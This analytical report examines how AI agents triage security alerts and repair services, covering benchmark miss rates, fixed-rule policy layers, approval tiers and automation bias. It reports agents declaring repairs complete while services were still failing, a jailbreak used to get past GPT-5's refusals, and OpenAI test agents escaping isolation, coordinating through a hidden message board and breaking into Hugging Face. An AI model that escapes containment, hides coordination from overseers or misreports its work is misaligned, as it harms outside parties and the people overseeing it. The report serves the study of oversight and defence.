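The breakdown of the 1,247 alerts by detection rule raises doubts about what ALERT-BENCH measures. Two rules, both for errors that a web server returns when it rejects a request, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed the rest would have escalated 17.6% of all alerts for review, missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms. AIDA did worse on both missed attacks and false alarms.

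That filter's success means that a good score on this sample could come from careful investigation or from a readiness to escalate web server errors. The filter itself would be useless as a product, because someone would need the answers to write it, and ordinary visitors to a busy public website trigger the same errors by following dead links. AIDA closed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from the two website scans. These alerts are more informative, but five are too few for a conclusion, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge. For three of AIDA's seven misses, the logs also contain a harmless line that is identical except for the time and process number, so the line alone could not have shown whether it came from an attack.

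The researchers tried only AIDA on a second scenario, which had 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. This is encouraging because the prompts had not changed. But with so few attack alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 24%. The second scenario also comes from the same family of datasets as the first.

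The 40% is also a miss rate per alert, not the share of incidents that go unnoticed. The 225 attack alerts belonged to a single campaign, and even CoVe escalated 67 of them, so an analyst would have had many chances to spot it. The miss rate per alert matters most for a quiet intruder who sets off only one or two alerts. Some security teams would close the scanning alerts on purpose, because scans of public websites are common and most lead to nothing further.

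The study includes no human analysts working on the same alerts. A 3.1% miss rate may be better or worse than theirs.

### Higher scores when the evidence is supplied

Newer models did much better on SIABench, a test published in March in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026). Its triage part has 135 network alerts, 55 of them real attacks. The agent had to label each alert a true or false positive.

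| Model | Attacks labelled false positives (of 55) | Harmless alerts labelled true positives (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

If these labels decided what to close, the miss rates would range from 1.8% to 14.5%. Part of the improvement over GPT-4.1 may come from better models, but the task is also easier. SIABench gives the agent a recording of the network traffic around the alert, in pieces of about 10,000 packets. The agent needs the right tools to read the recording, but it already has the relevant evidence. In ALERT-BENCH, agents had to work out what to search for in four days of logs. Many of their misses came from searches that returned nothing, and SIABench hardly tests for that mistake.

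Real attacks also make up a larger share of the alerts in SIABench, at 41%, compared with 18% in ALERT-BENCH and far less in most SOCs. GPT-5 missed three of only 55 attacks, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Jajodia and colleagues also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, because GPT-5 refused some of the tasks in their wider test. A company couldn't sensibly rely on a jailbreak in daily work.

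The other part of SIABench is closer to a full investigation. It contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which machine the attacker scanned from and which file started the infection. On average, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of an incident's questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 did so in five. For both models, a wrong answer to an early question often led to wrong answers later. Good triage scores on supplied evidence are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent copes when each step depends on what it found before.

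### Agents that repair services

Tests of IT-operations agents are more recent, but they mostly measure diagnosis and repair. In *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the service failures. The leading models scored below 50% on finding the cause of failures when Artificial Analysis and IBM released *ITBench-AA* in May 2026. In *SREGym* (2026), between 40.4% and 78.5% of repairs succeeded, depending on the agent and model. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

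*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from tests of ten combinations of model and software on 20 repair tasks in running business applications. Twelve of the tasks involved several faults. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived checks such as a restart, and the agent changed nothing it wasn't allowed to change. The best configuration, with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

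An agent in this test finishes by declaring the repair complete, which is much like closing an alert. In 756 of the 1,948 failed attempts, agents did this while the service was still outside its normal limits. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still draining, and sometimes the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that nobody had cleaned up. On the tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts, yet declared the repair complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 passed. For the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the success rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

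*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to a working day. About 60 faults occur over an hour, often several at once. The agent reads the alerts every two minutes and has to notice for itself that something is wrong. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often grouped the alerts correctly and found the cause, but they almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active.

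None of these benchmarks appears to score the decision to escalate. Fu and colleagues compare 13 of them on eight properties, including whether agents can make repairs and whether the benchmark checks for collateral damage, but none of the eight covers handing a case to a person. ORCA-bench probably comes closest, because it can reveal agents that raise false alarms. Fu and colleagues say that 195 of its 1,079 tasks contain no fault, and that the weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

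The scoring rules discourage escalation. In Incident-Arena, an agent that stops and asks for help scores zero, the same as one whose repair fails. In SRE-Marathon, a third of the credit for each fault is for grouping its alerts, a third for finding the cause and a third for the repair. An agent that finds the cause earns two thirds whether it then calls an engineer or tries a useless repair. Tian and colleagues report risky interventions separately, but only an attempt at a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, reduces the score.

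This kind of scoring doesn't penalize a failed repair, so under the cost rule an agent should attempt one at any chance of success above zero. This matters more if developers train agents on the metrics, as Tian and colleagues suggest they could, than if people only use the scores to compare products. Training of this kind would give an agent no incentive to learn when to ask for help.

The omission is serious because people still seem to be much better at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Given that gap, escalating at the right time would often be the most useful thing an agent could do.

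### What a 98% accuracy claim leaves out

Buyers of triage products mostly see accuracy figures, such as CrowdStrike's claim of over 98% for its own. Accuracy, like the share of correct closures, can be high even when a product misses many real incidents. Direct-Prompt's accuracy in ALERT-BENCH was 92.6%.

A system that is 98% accurate on 1,000 alerts makes 20 mistakes. If 20 of the alerts are real incidents, the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the mistakes could all be false alarms or all be misses. If 500 of the alerts are real, the miss rate can't exceed 4%. GPT-5 had 98% accuracy on the larger of the two SIABench datasets, where half the alerts were attacks. Both of its mistakes were misses, so its miss rate was 4%. With the same accuracy in a SOC where one alert in 50 is real, it could miss every real incident.

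Sample size is also easy to overlook. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a triage agent with perfect precision and recall (no false alarms and no misses) on a test of six invented alerts. A simple set of rules caught 75% of the alerts that represented attacks. With only six alerts in the test, that must mean three out of four, so the agent caught just one more attack than the rules did. A system that misses one attack in four would still catch all four about 32% of the time.

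Vendors disclose little that would help a buyer work out a miss rate from such a figure. CrowdStrike at least says that its benchmark is its own analysts' decisions, while Google's announcement gives no error rates. The headline numbers from Elastic and SentinelOne measure speed and volume, not how many of the closed alerts were real incidents.

Four counts would be enough for a start: real incidents escalated, real incidents closed, harmless alerts escalated and harmless alerts closed. A buyer would also want the counts broken down by type of alert, and would want to know the model version and who decided which incidents were real. A vendor that publishes an accuracy figure must already have judged each verdict in its test right or wrong, so it should be able to supply the four counts without new testing.

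## Can a fixed rule limit what the model may decide?

An organisation that doesn't know its model's miss rate can still limit the harm from the model's mistakes by putting a **policy layer** around it. This layer consists of fixed rules, written in ordinary software, that determine what the model's verdict can trigger. The rules can keep some alerts away from the model and override its verdict on others, however confident it is. People who control text that the model reads may sway its verdict, so at least some of the rules should depend on something other than that verdict.

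### From signal to closure

Canale tested a policy layer in the simulated technology company where he also trained his small triage model. It handles each alert in this order:

1. A rare and severe signal, such as a program breaking out of the isolated container it runs in, goes straight to an analyst.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to an analyst, and the model never reads it.
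3. The model reads the remaining alerts. If it calls one benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, the system closes the alert.
4. Everything else goes to an analyst.

An ordinary program calculates the risk score. Whenever a detection rule fires, the program gives the signal a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the risk r of the person or machine involved to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). A rule that fires ten times a day gets half the weight of an equally serious one that almost never fires.

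Suppose an employee's account sets off four signals within a few minutes, each with a weight of 0.5. The risk rises to 0.5, then 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94. The system raises an alert when the second signal takes the risk past 0.7. The model may still close the alert at that point, but not after the fourth signal.

The risk halves every six hours, so the same four signals spread evenly over two days would not raise an alert. A longer half-life would catch more slow attacks but require a lot of review time. When Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

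Rules like these are easy to check. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) points out that people can inspect fixed rules, reproduce their results and test them at boundary values. A tester could submit one alert with a risk of 0.89 and another with 0.90, and confirm that only the second bypasses the model.

It is harder to check whether 0.9 is the right number. The risk score ranks alerts but isn't a probability, so 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack. The confidence limit would be right if the model's confidence were well calibrated and a miss were only as bad as ten reviews. Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. One of the two commercial models he used scored 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, and the other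 scored 0.18.

### Triage with and without the limits

Canale first gave the models more freedom. Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite read every alert from a simple detection stage and closed any they called benign with at least 0.7 confidence. The detection stage had found 39 of the 73 attacks in the simulated logs. An attack counts as lost if a model closes every alert about it.

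| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Flash-lite, with limits on confidence and risk | 7.3 | 11 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The last row adds the two 0.9 limits, which Canale calls a harness. The harness recovered six of the 17 attacks flash-lite had lost.

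To recover those six attacks, the harness sent analysts only 21 more alerts over the day and a half that Canale scored, 14 about attacks and seven harmless. That is 3.5 reviews per recovered attack, or about $88 at $25 a review. The other 11 attacks were still missed because flash-lite rated their alerts benign with at least 90% confidence and none of the alerts reached the risk limit.

### The complete pipeline

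Canale then built a pipeline with all four steps and a better detection stage, which passes part of each signal's weight on to connected people, machines and services. In three simulated two-day periods, this stage found 127 of 209 attacks. The model's verdict could affect only 25 of these, because the other 102 reached analysts regardless, through either the direct route or the risk limit.

| Model at the end of the pipeline | Attacks lost (of the 25) | False alarms a day |
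|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, supervised, one epoch | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, supervised, two epochs | 0 | 10.2 |
| Small model, one epoch, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |

The fixed rules limit how many attacks a model can lose. A model that closed every alert the rules allowed it to close would have lost at most 25 of the 127 detected attacks, or 20%. The one-epoch model did very badly, losing 15 of the 25 it could have lost, but that was only 12% of the detected attacks. The confidence limit didn't restrain this model, which outputs a confidence of 0.9 with every answer.

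The limits on closing explain only part of Gemini 4's perfect result. When Canale removed them and sent every alert to the model, Gemini 4 lost four of the 127 attacks (3%), compared with 12 of 39 behind the simple detection stage. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new detection stage, which usually raises several alerts about the same attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. If an attack triggered only one alert, with a moderate risk score, and the model closed it, the attack would be missed.

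The order of the rules doesn't change the outcome, because the harness would block any closure at a risk of 0.9 or more anyway. Applying the risk limit first avoids 19% of the model calls, and the riskiest alerts reach analysts without waiting the seven seconds that Gemini 4 typically takes.

Canale fixed the configuration and generated three new simulated periods. This time Gemini 4 lost four attacks. That isn't surprising, since losing none of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. Gemini 4 can also give different answers to the same alert. It kept one attack's only alert open in the original run but closed it when Canale rescored it.

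### Attacks that the rules don't know

Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack. The pipeline found 88% of attacks of those types in the first three periods, but only 17% (14 of 81) of attacks of ten types he added later. Gemini 4 had no effect on either figure. Most of the new attacks never raised an alert, so they never reached the policy layer, and no limit on closing alerts could have helped catch them.

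One of the gaps was bulk data copying that shows up in only one system's log. Canale closed much of it with a new rule that compares the volume of data with the normal amount for that user, table and hour. The rule found 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false alarms. A version that ignored the hour flagged the nightly backups instead. Canale wrote the rule after seeing the attacks it was meant to catch, so the result shows that people can repair a known gap, but not how they would find the next one.

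These results come from a simulation based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 people and suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one. Every system keeps logs, and the software can always identify each device's owner. Canale also ran his detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contain known activity by a red team (people hired to imitate attackers). With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the methods detected red-team activity only once. The absolute figures may therefore greatly overstate performance in a real SOC. The comparison between the same model with and without limits is more likely to carry over, because both versions had the same advantages.

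### Closing alerts by query

Elastic uses fixed rules to close alerts before any model reads them. Its security team believes a query should handle every check it can resolve. A query gives the same answer each time and anyone can read its condition, while a model may invent facts or reason differently on a second run. The engineers who write a detection rule tag it with a category, which determines the checks that run on its alerts. Each closure is labeled with the check that caused it.

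Closing alerts by query also saves money. Elastic pays $0.69 for each alert that its specialised agents investigate, and paid $3.42 in a version with one general agent. At $0.69 per alert, closing 10,000 alerts a month by query saves $6,900 a month.

Closing queries need closer scrutiny than escalation rules, even though both are equally easy to read. A bad limit in Canale's policy layer can send people too many alerts, and they will complain. A bad closing query causes the same miss every time the situation recurs. Elastic's query for recent low-risk logins, which doesn't check the user, may be an example.

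Elastic reports that its AI verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct after it gave the agents more context, including analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. The 92% figure doesn't cover the query closures and, like other accuracy figures, doesn't show the miss rate.

### Tiers for repairs and containment

A single limit on risk or confidence isn't enough at the action gate, because mistakenly deleting a database does far more harm than mistakenly looking up an address. Designers usually sort actions into tiers by how much damage each can do and how easily someone can undo it. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes three tiers.

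| Tier | Examples | Needed before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up an address, summarising a case | Nothing |
| 2 | Reversible containment, drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Actions that affect customers, bind the organisation legally or are hard to reverse | Approval by a named person, with a recorded reason |

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another design for security teams, is more permissive in the middle tier. It lets the system quarantine a mailbox automatically after a second agent has checked the reasoning. This check may not help much, since self-review often made decisions worse in ALERT-BENCH, although the second agent's task here is narrower.

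The limit also depends on what assigns each action to its tier. In the three-tier design above, the main agent does this itself, based partly on its confidence in its findings. If it underestimates a case's severity, it could put a dangerous action in a low tier, so the limit is only partly outside the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that run cloud software, which avoids this problem by connecting the agent to the systems it manages only through a separate gateway. The gateway's rules depend on the kind of action and where it takes place. An agent may change a development system freely, but it needs approval to change a production system and can never delete anything there.

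### Undoing a mistake

An action belongs in a low-risk tier only if undoing it works in practice. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, classes an action as low-risk if it has a well-tested rollback path, and classes changes to a database's structure as high-risk. HiveMQ tells customers to ask how long it takes to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before then. By that test, an email to a customer is irreversible. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which lets agents restart parts of a service, also treats payments and messages to users as irreversible and requires emergency approval for them. By default, Microsoft's agent for cloud services instead asks for approval to restart a server but not to send an email.

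*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns reversibility into a number. Let r be how easily someone can undo an action, from 0 to 1, and B its blast radius, meaning how much of the service it could affect. The system calculates

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

and acts alone if the result reaches a threshold. B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration in the current incident. From 30 hand-labelled recoveries, the researchers set r at 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration and at only 0.10 for a restart. The low value for restarts makes sense, because nobody can give back the requests that a restart interrupts.

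The weakness is that B_max is the largest blast radius among the options the agent is considering, so an action's score depends on the alternatives. Suppose a restart could affect 1,000 customers. If the agent is also considering a repair that could affect 10,000, the restart scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If the restart has the largest blast radius of the options, it scores 0.10. The same restart may therefore run automatically or need approval depending on the other options, and adding a drastic one makes the rest look safer. A fixed maximum, such as 500 customers, would not have this problem.

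In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on Microsoft's Azure network, describes fixed limits of this kind in a deployed system that repairs a large cloud provider's network. Each agent may act only on certain data centres or types of device. Other limits restrict how often it acts and how many devices it affects at once. Before an action, the system checks that enough spare equipment is working and that no other operation would add to the damage. If the possible damage exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and calls a person.

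The system saves a device's configuration before changing it, tests the device afterwards, and restores the old configuration if the test fails. A separate test is important because agents often declare a repair complete too early, as they did in Incident-Arena.

Malik also describes circuit breakers, which reduce an agent's authority when too many of its repairs in one category fail. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a similar breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a repair doesn't improve the signal that triggered it. The closing gate has no equally simple breaker, because wrongly closing an alert doesn't cause a health check to fail.

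According to Malik, the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures without human involvement. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those had a visible effect on customers. These are the developer's own figures, and Malik does not give the number of incidents behind them.

### When nobody answers

An approval rule needs a deadline and a default. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to one exact command and lets it expire, so permission to restart one server at 2 a.m. doesn't cover a different server, or the same server at 5 a.m.

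If nobody answers within five minutes, HiveMQ's platform goes ahead by default, but customers can set it to skip the action for now or cancel it instead. HiveMQ advises cancellation for high-impact actions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for controlling business agents, allows only ending the operation or keeping it on hold.

If an agent proceeds when nobody responds, people can veto its action only if somebody is watching. At three in the morning, the agent may effectively have full autonomy after a five-minute delay. HiveMQ suggests notifying an on-call person or running the agent only during staffed hours. It recommends a short deadline followed by automatic execution only for actions that are acceptable to run without approval.

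Cancelling an unanswered request isn't always safe either, because an intruder can keep working while the request expires. A better default for containment is often a smaller step that management has already approved. For example, if a request to disable an account goes unanswered for five minutes, the system could end the account's current sessions, which means the user has to log in again, and phone a second person about disabling the account.

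### Are fixed rules too slow for fast attacks?

*Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair at machine speed. *Assume Autonomy* (Ferguson, 2026) also warns of AI attacks that are too fast for human defences. The concern is reasonable, since no approval process could keep up with the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike observed.

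Waiting for people to approve actions causes delay, but applying a fixed rule takes almost no time. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, services with a fast automatic restart recovered in about 10 seconds without a model and about 23 seconds with one. A rule can also authorise an action in advance. IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) quotes Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, who would let an agent isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds when the evidence is clear. He would require approval for some actions that are harder to reverse or have wider effects, and forbid others entirely. People would then spend their time setting the limits instead of approving every step.

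The earlier cost formula supports this. In the example of disabling an account, acting at once was right whenever the chance of an intrusion was above about 9%. Management can calculate that threshold before an incident and write it into a rule.

Slankamenac expects that perhaps 1% or 2% of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse. Canale's simulation suggests a higher share. In one of its arrangements, a person reviewed every alert. In another, the system isolated a person or machine whenever the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 0.8 confidence, closed the alerts the model classified as benign, and left the rest to people.

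| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts and closes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrong actions a day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks, largely because the model also closed alerts about real attacks. Containing machines and closing alerts are separate permissions, so an organisation could let the system isolate machines at once and still send every other alert to a person. This should keep much of the speed without missing those attacks, although Canale did not simulate that combination. Two wrong actions in 16 would be acceptable for ending a session, which required 75% confidence in the earlier example, but not for wiping a laptop, which required 99.5%. Raising the confidence limit to 0.95 helped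 only a little, leaving 1.3 wrong actions out of 14 a day.

The objection that fixed rules are crude is harder to answer. Suppose a rule lets the system isolate at most ten laptops an hour, so that a mistaken agent can't shut down the whole company. If ransomware reaches 200 laptops in that hour, the rule stops the system from isolating the other 190. But without the limit, a mistaken agent could again shut down the company. Under a sensible rule, the system calls a person well before the tenth isolation, perhaps at the fifth, and lets that person raise the limit immediately, though this works only if someone answers the call.

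## What happens after the machine escalates?

An alert helps only if the person who receives it recognises the incident and somebody then acts on it. On the invented day with 20 real incidents, the system escalated 16. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) found that professional analysts confirmed 88% of the phishing emails that an agent had correctly labelled malicious. At that rate, analysts would recognise about 14 of the 16 incidents, and the overall miss rate would rise from 20% to about 30%.

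### How a verdict changes the analyst's judgement

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag.

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested for both errors with 167 security analysts and Microsoft's phishing triage agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked unaided. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. A third group got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in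 each queue, a harmless email marked "malicious" and a malicious one marked "not malicious".

The table gives the share of emails that analysts judged wrongly. The unaided analysts did not see the labels.

| Email | Unaided | Shown the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, labelled malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Phishing, labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 35% | 14% |

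The differences for emails labelled malicious are small enough to be due to chance, so Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept those verdicts. They deferred much more to "harmless" verdicts, and missed nearly half of the phishing emails labelled harmless.

The verdict seems mainly to have raised the analysts' own threshold, so that they wanted more evidence before they called an email malicious. They could still distinguish phishing almost as well as the unaided analysts. Their d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart, comes to about 1.2 on emails labelled harmless, compared with 1.3 for the unaided analysts. The higher threshold was partly reasonable, since they knew that 95% of these verdicts were right. The trial's scoring also put little weight on misses. It gave four points for identifying a phishing email and one for identifying a harmless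 one, so "malicious" was the better answer only when the chance of phishing was above 20%. If a review costs $25 and a miss costs $50,000, an analyst should keep investigating at far lower odds.

Microsoft's agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and Bono argues that this is the right design because analysts would mostly agree with it. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, mostly because they skipped those emails. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of the phishing emails. If one in 20 "harmless" verdicts is wrong, analysts who checked them would find one phishing email for every 37 they read and raise about five false alarms. At 1.8 minutes per email, that would take a little over an hour. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they only add up in minutes.) Many companies would pay for an hour of an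 analyst's time to stop a phishing attack.

Bono also estimates what happens when the agent finds 80% of phishing emails and closes the rest. Together, the agent and the analyst catch 70%, compared with 79% for unaided analysts. Adjusting for experience reduces the drop to four percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Bono takes this as a sign that the agent speeds up the work without reducing protection, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real drop of a few points.

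Bono's analysts deferred to the agent's "harmless" verdicts even though they were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay. Some earlier research had suggested that professionals are less prone to automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task.

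### Approval by habit

At the action gate, a person usually sees a request to approve. The danger is **approval by habit**, or "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%.

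A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't reading the requests. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97% of them. To test whether reviewers are reading, someone has to plant a request that should be refused.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). This classifier was the basis of the "auto mode" that Anthropic was about to make the default. The testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 89.6%.

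The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Rarity probably contributes to this decline, because people looking for something uncommon tend to overlook it after seeing only harmless cases. The study cannot separate this effect from tiredness or haste, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

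The 13.6% figure may be too low for a SOC, because the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt anything of theirs, and because Anthropic was making the case for its own product. However, data from real use also favor auto mode. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so this was not a controlled comparison.

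These results also change the cost rule, which assumed that a reviewer recognises every real incident. If the reviewer recognises only a share s, a review prevents s × c_m instead of c_m, and the threshold for closing an alert rises from c_r/c_m to c_r/(s × c_m). If a review costs $25 and a miss costs $50,000, the threshold rises from 0.05% to about 0.09% when s is 54%, as in Bono's trial, and to about 0.37% when s is 13.6%. Careless review therefore makes closing more alerts look sensible, so an organisation that uses its reviewers' actual performance in the rule should first ask whether it can improve that performance.

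### Requests that people read

One improvement is to show the evidence with the request. Suppose a system needs approval to disable the account behind the night-time login. "Disable this account? Approve / Deny" gives the reviewer nothing to check. A better request would list the unknown laptop, the anonymising service, the files opened since the login, and what the employee would lose if the system is wrong.

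Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan gives them more to disagree with, although they may also reject plans as a matter of taste. Context also helps automated reviewers. When Anthropic gave its classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

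The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for evidence. In Bono's trial, the planted "harmless" verdicts came with explanations that fit the emails, and nearly half of the analysts accepted them, even though they could open the emails with one click.

In a second design, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used it with medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, but the 560 include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate for wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make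 these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show how much bias the design prevents. The design does record each change of mind, which a SOC could use to find out whether the agent's verdicts improve its analysts' decisions. Unaided analysts in Bono's trial caught far more of the mislabelled phishing emails, but they also called 35% of correctly labelled harmless emails malicious. A team could therefore reserve independent judgement for alerts where a miss would be very damaging.

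The third design limits the number of requests each reviewer handles. Anthropic's figures support a limit well below 50 per session, although even the fresh testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. A limit works only if something else handles the remaining requests, such as a policy layer with fixed rules. In auto mode, the user takes over routine approvals only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

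The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests telling reviewers how often the system is wrong as one way to reduce automation bias. This may not be enough, since Bono's analysts had accurate figures.

### Five signals at OpenAI

A careful reviewer can still fail to stop an incident if the finding never reaches someone who will act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out through a shared service for installing software, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

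| Date | Signal | Who knew | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected network scanning | On-call responders | The activity came from a hacking test | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the software service | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had taken control of the service | Rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
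| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related activity | Security staff | A test was behaving unexpectedly | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both were probably investigating the same intrusion | Began containment and told Hugging Face |

People on the team first noticed the message board in May, about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings, states that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Whatever the team did with its observation, the information did not reach those leaders.

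On 27 June, a day after the agents obtained administrator access to the software service, the monitoring tool correctly raised an alert. The responders traced the scanning to the right test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network, but they advised against stopping the test. OpenAI gives no reason. One plausible explanation is that the responders expected a hacking test to produce hacking, so they could account for the alert without asking whether the agents had left the area where hacking was allowed.

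The responders on 5 July had stronger evidence. They found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover, and treated the problem as a compromised server. They took the service offline, withdrew credentials, blocked the known routes and reported the flaw to its maker. These repairs were sensible but did not address the agents' behaviour. Staff had known about the message board eight days earlier, and with that knowledge the leaders might have asked why agents in supposedly separate tests were working together. Instead, the tests restarted, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet.

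No alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning existed, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and at first nobody connected it to the break-in. The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

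### Raising an alert and acting on it

Escalation can fail even when the threshold works correctly. A lower alarm limit would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the alarm had already sounded and people had investigated it. No rule specified which findings must stop a test, and no one had the duty to apply such a rule.

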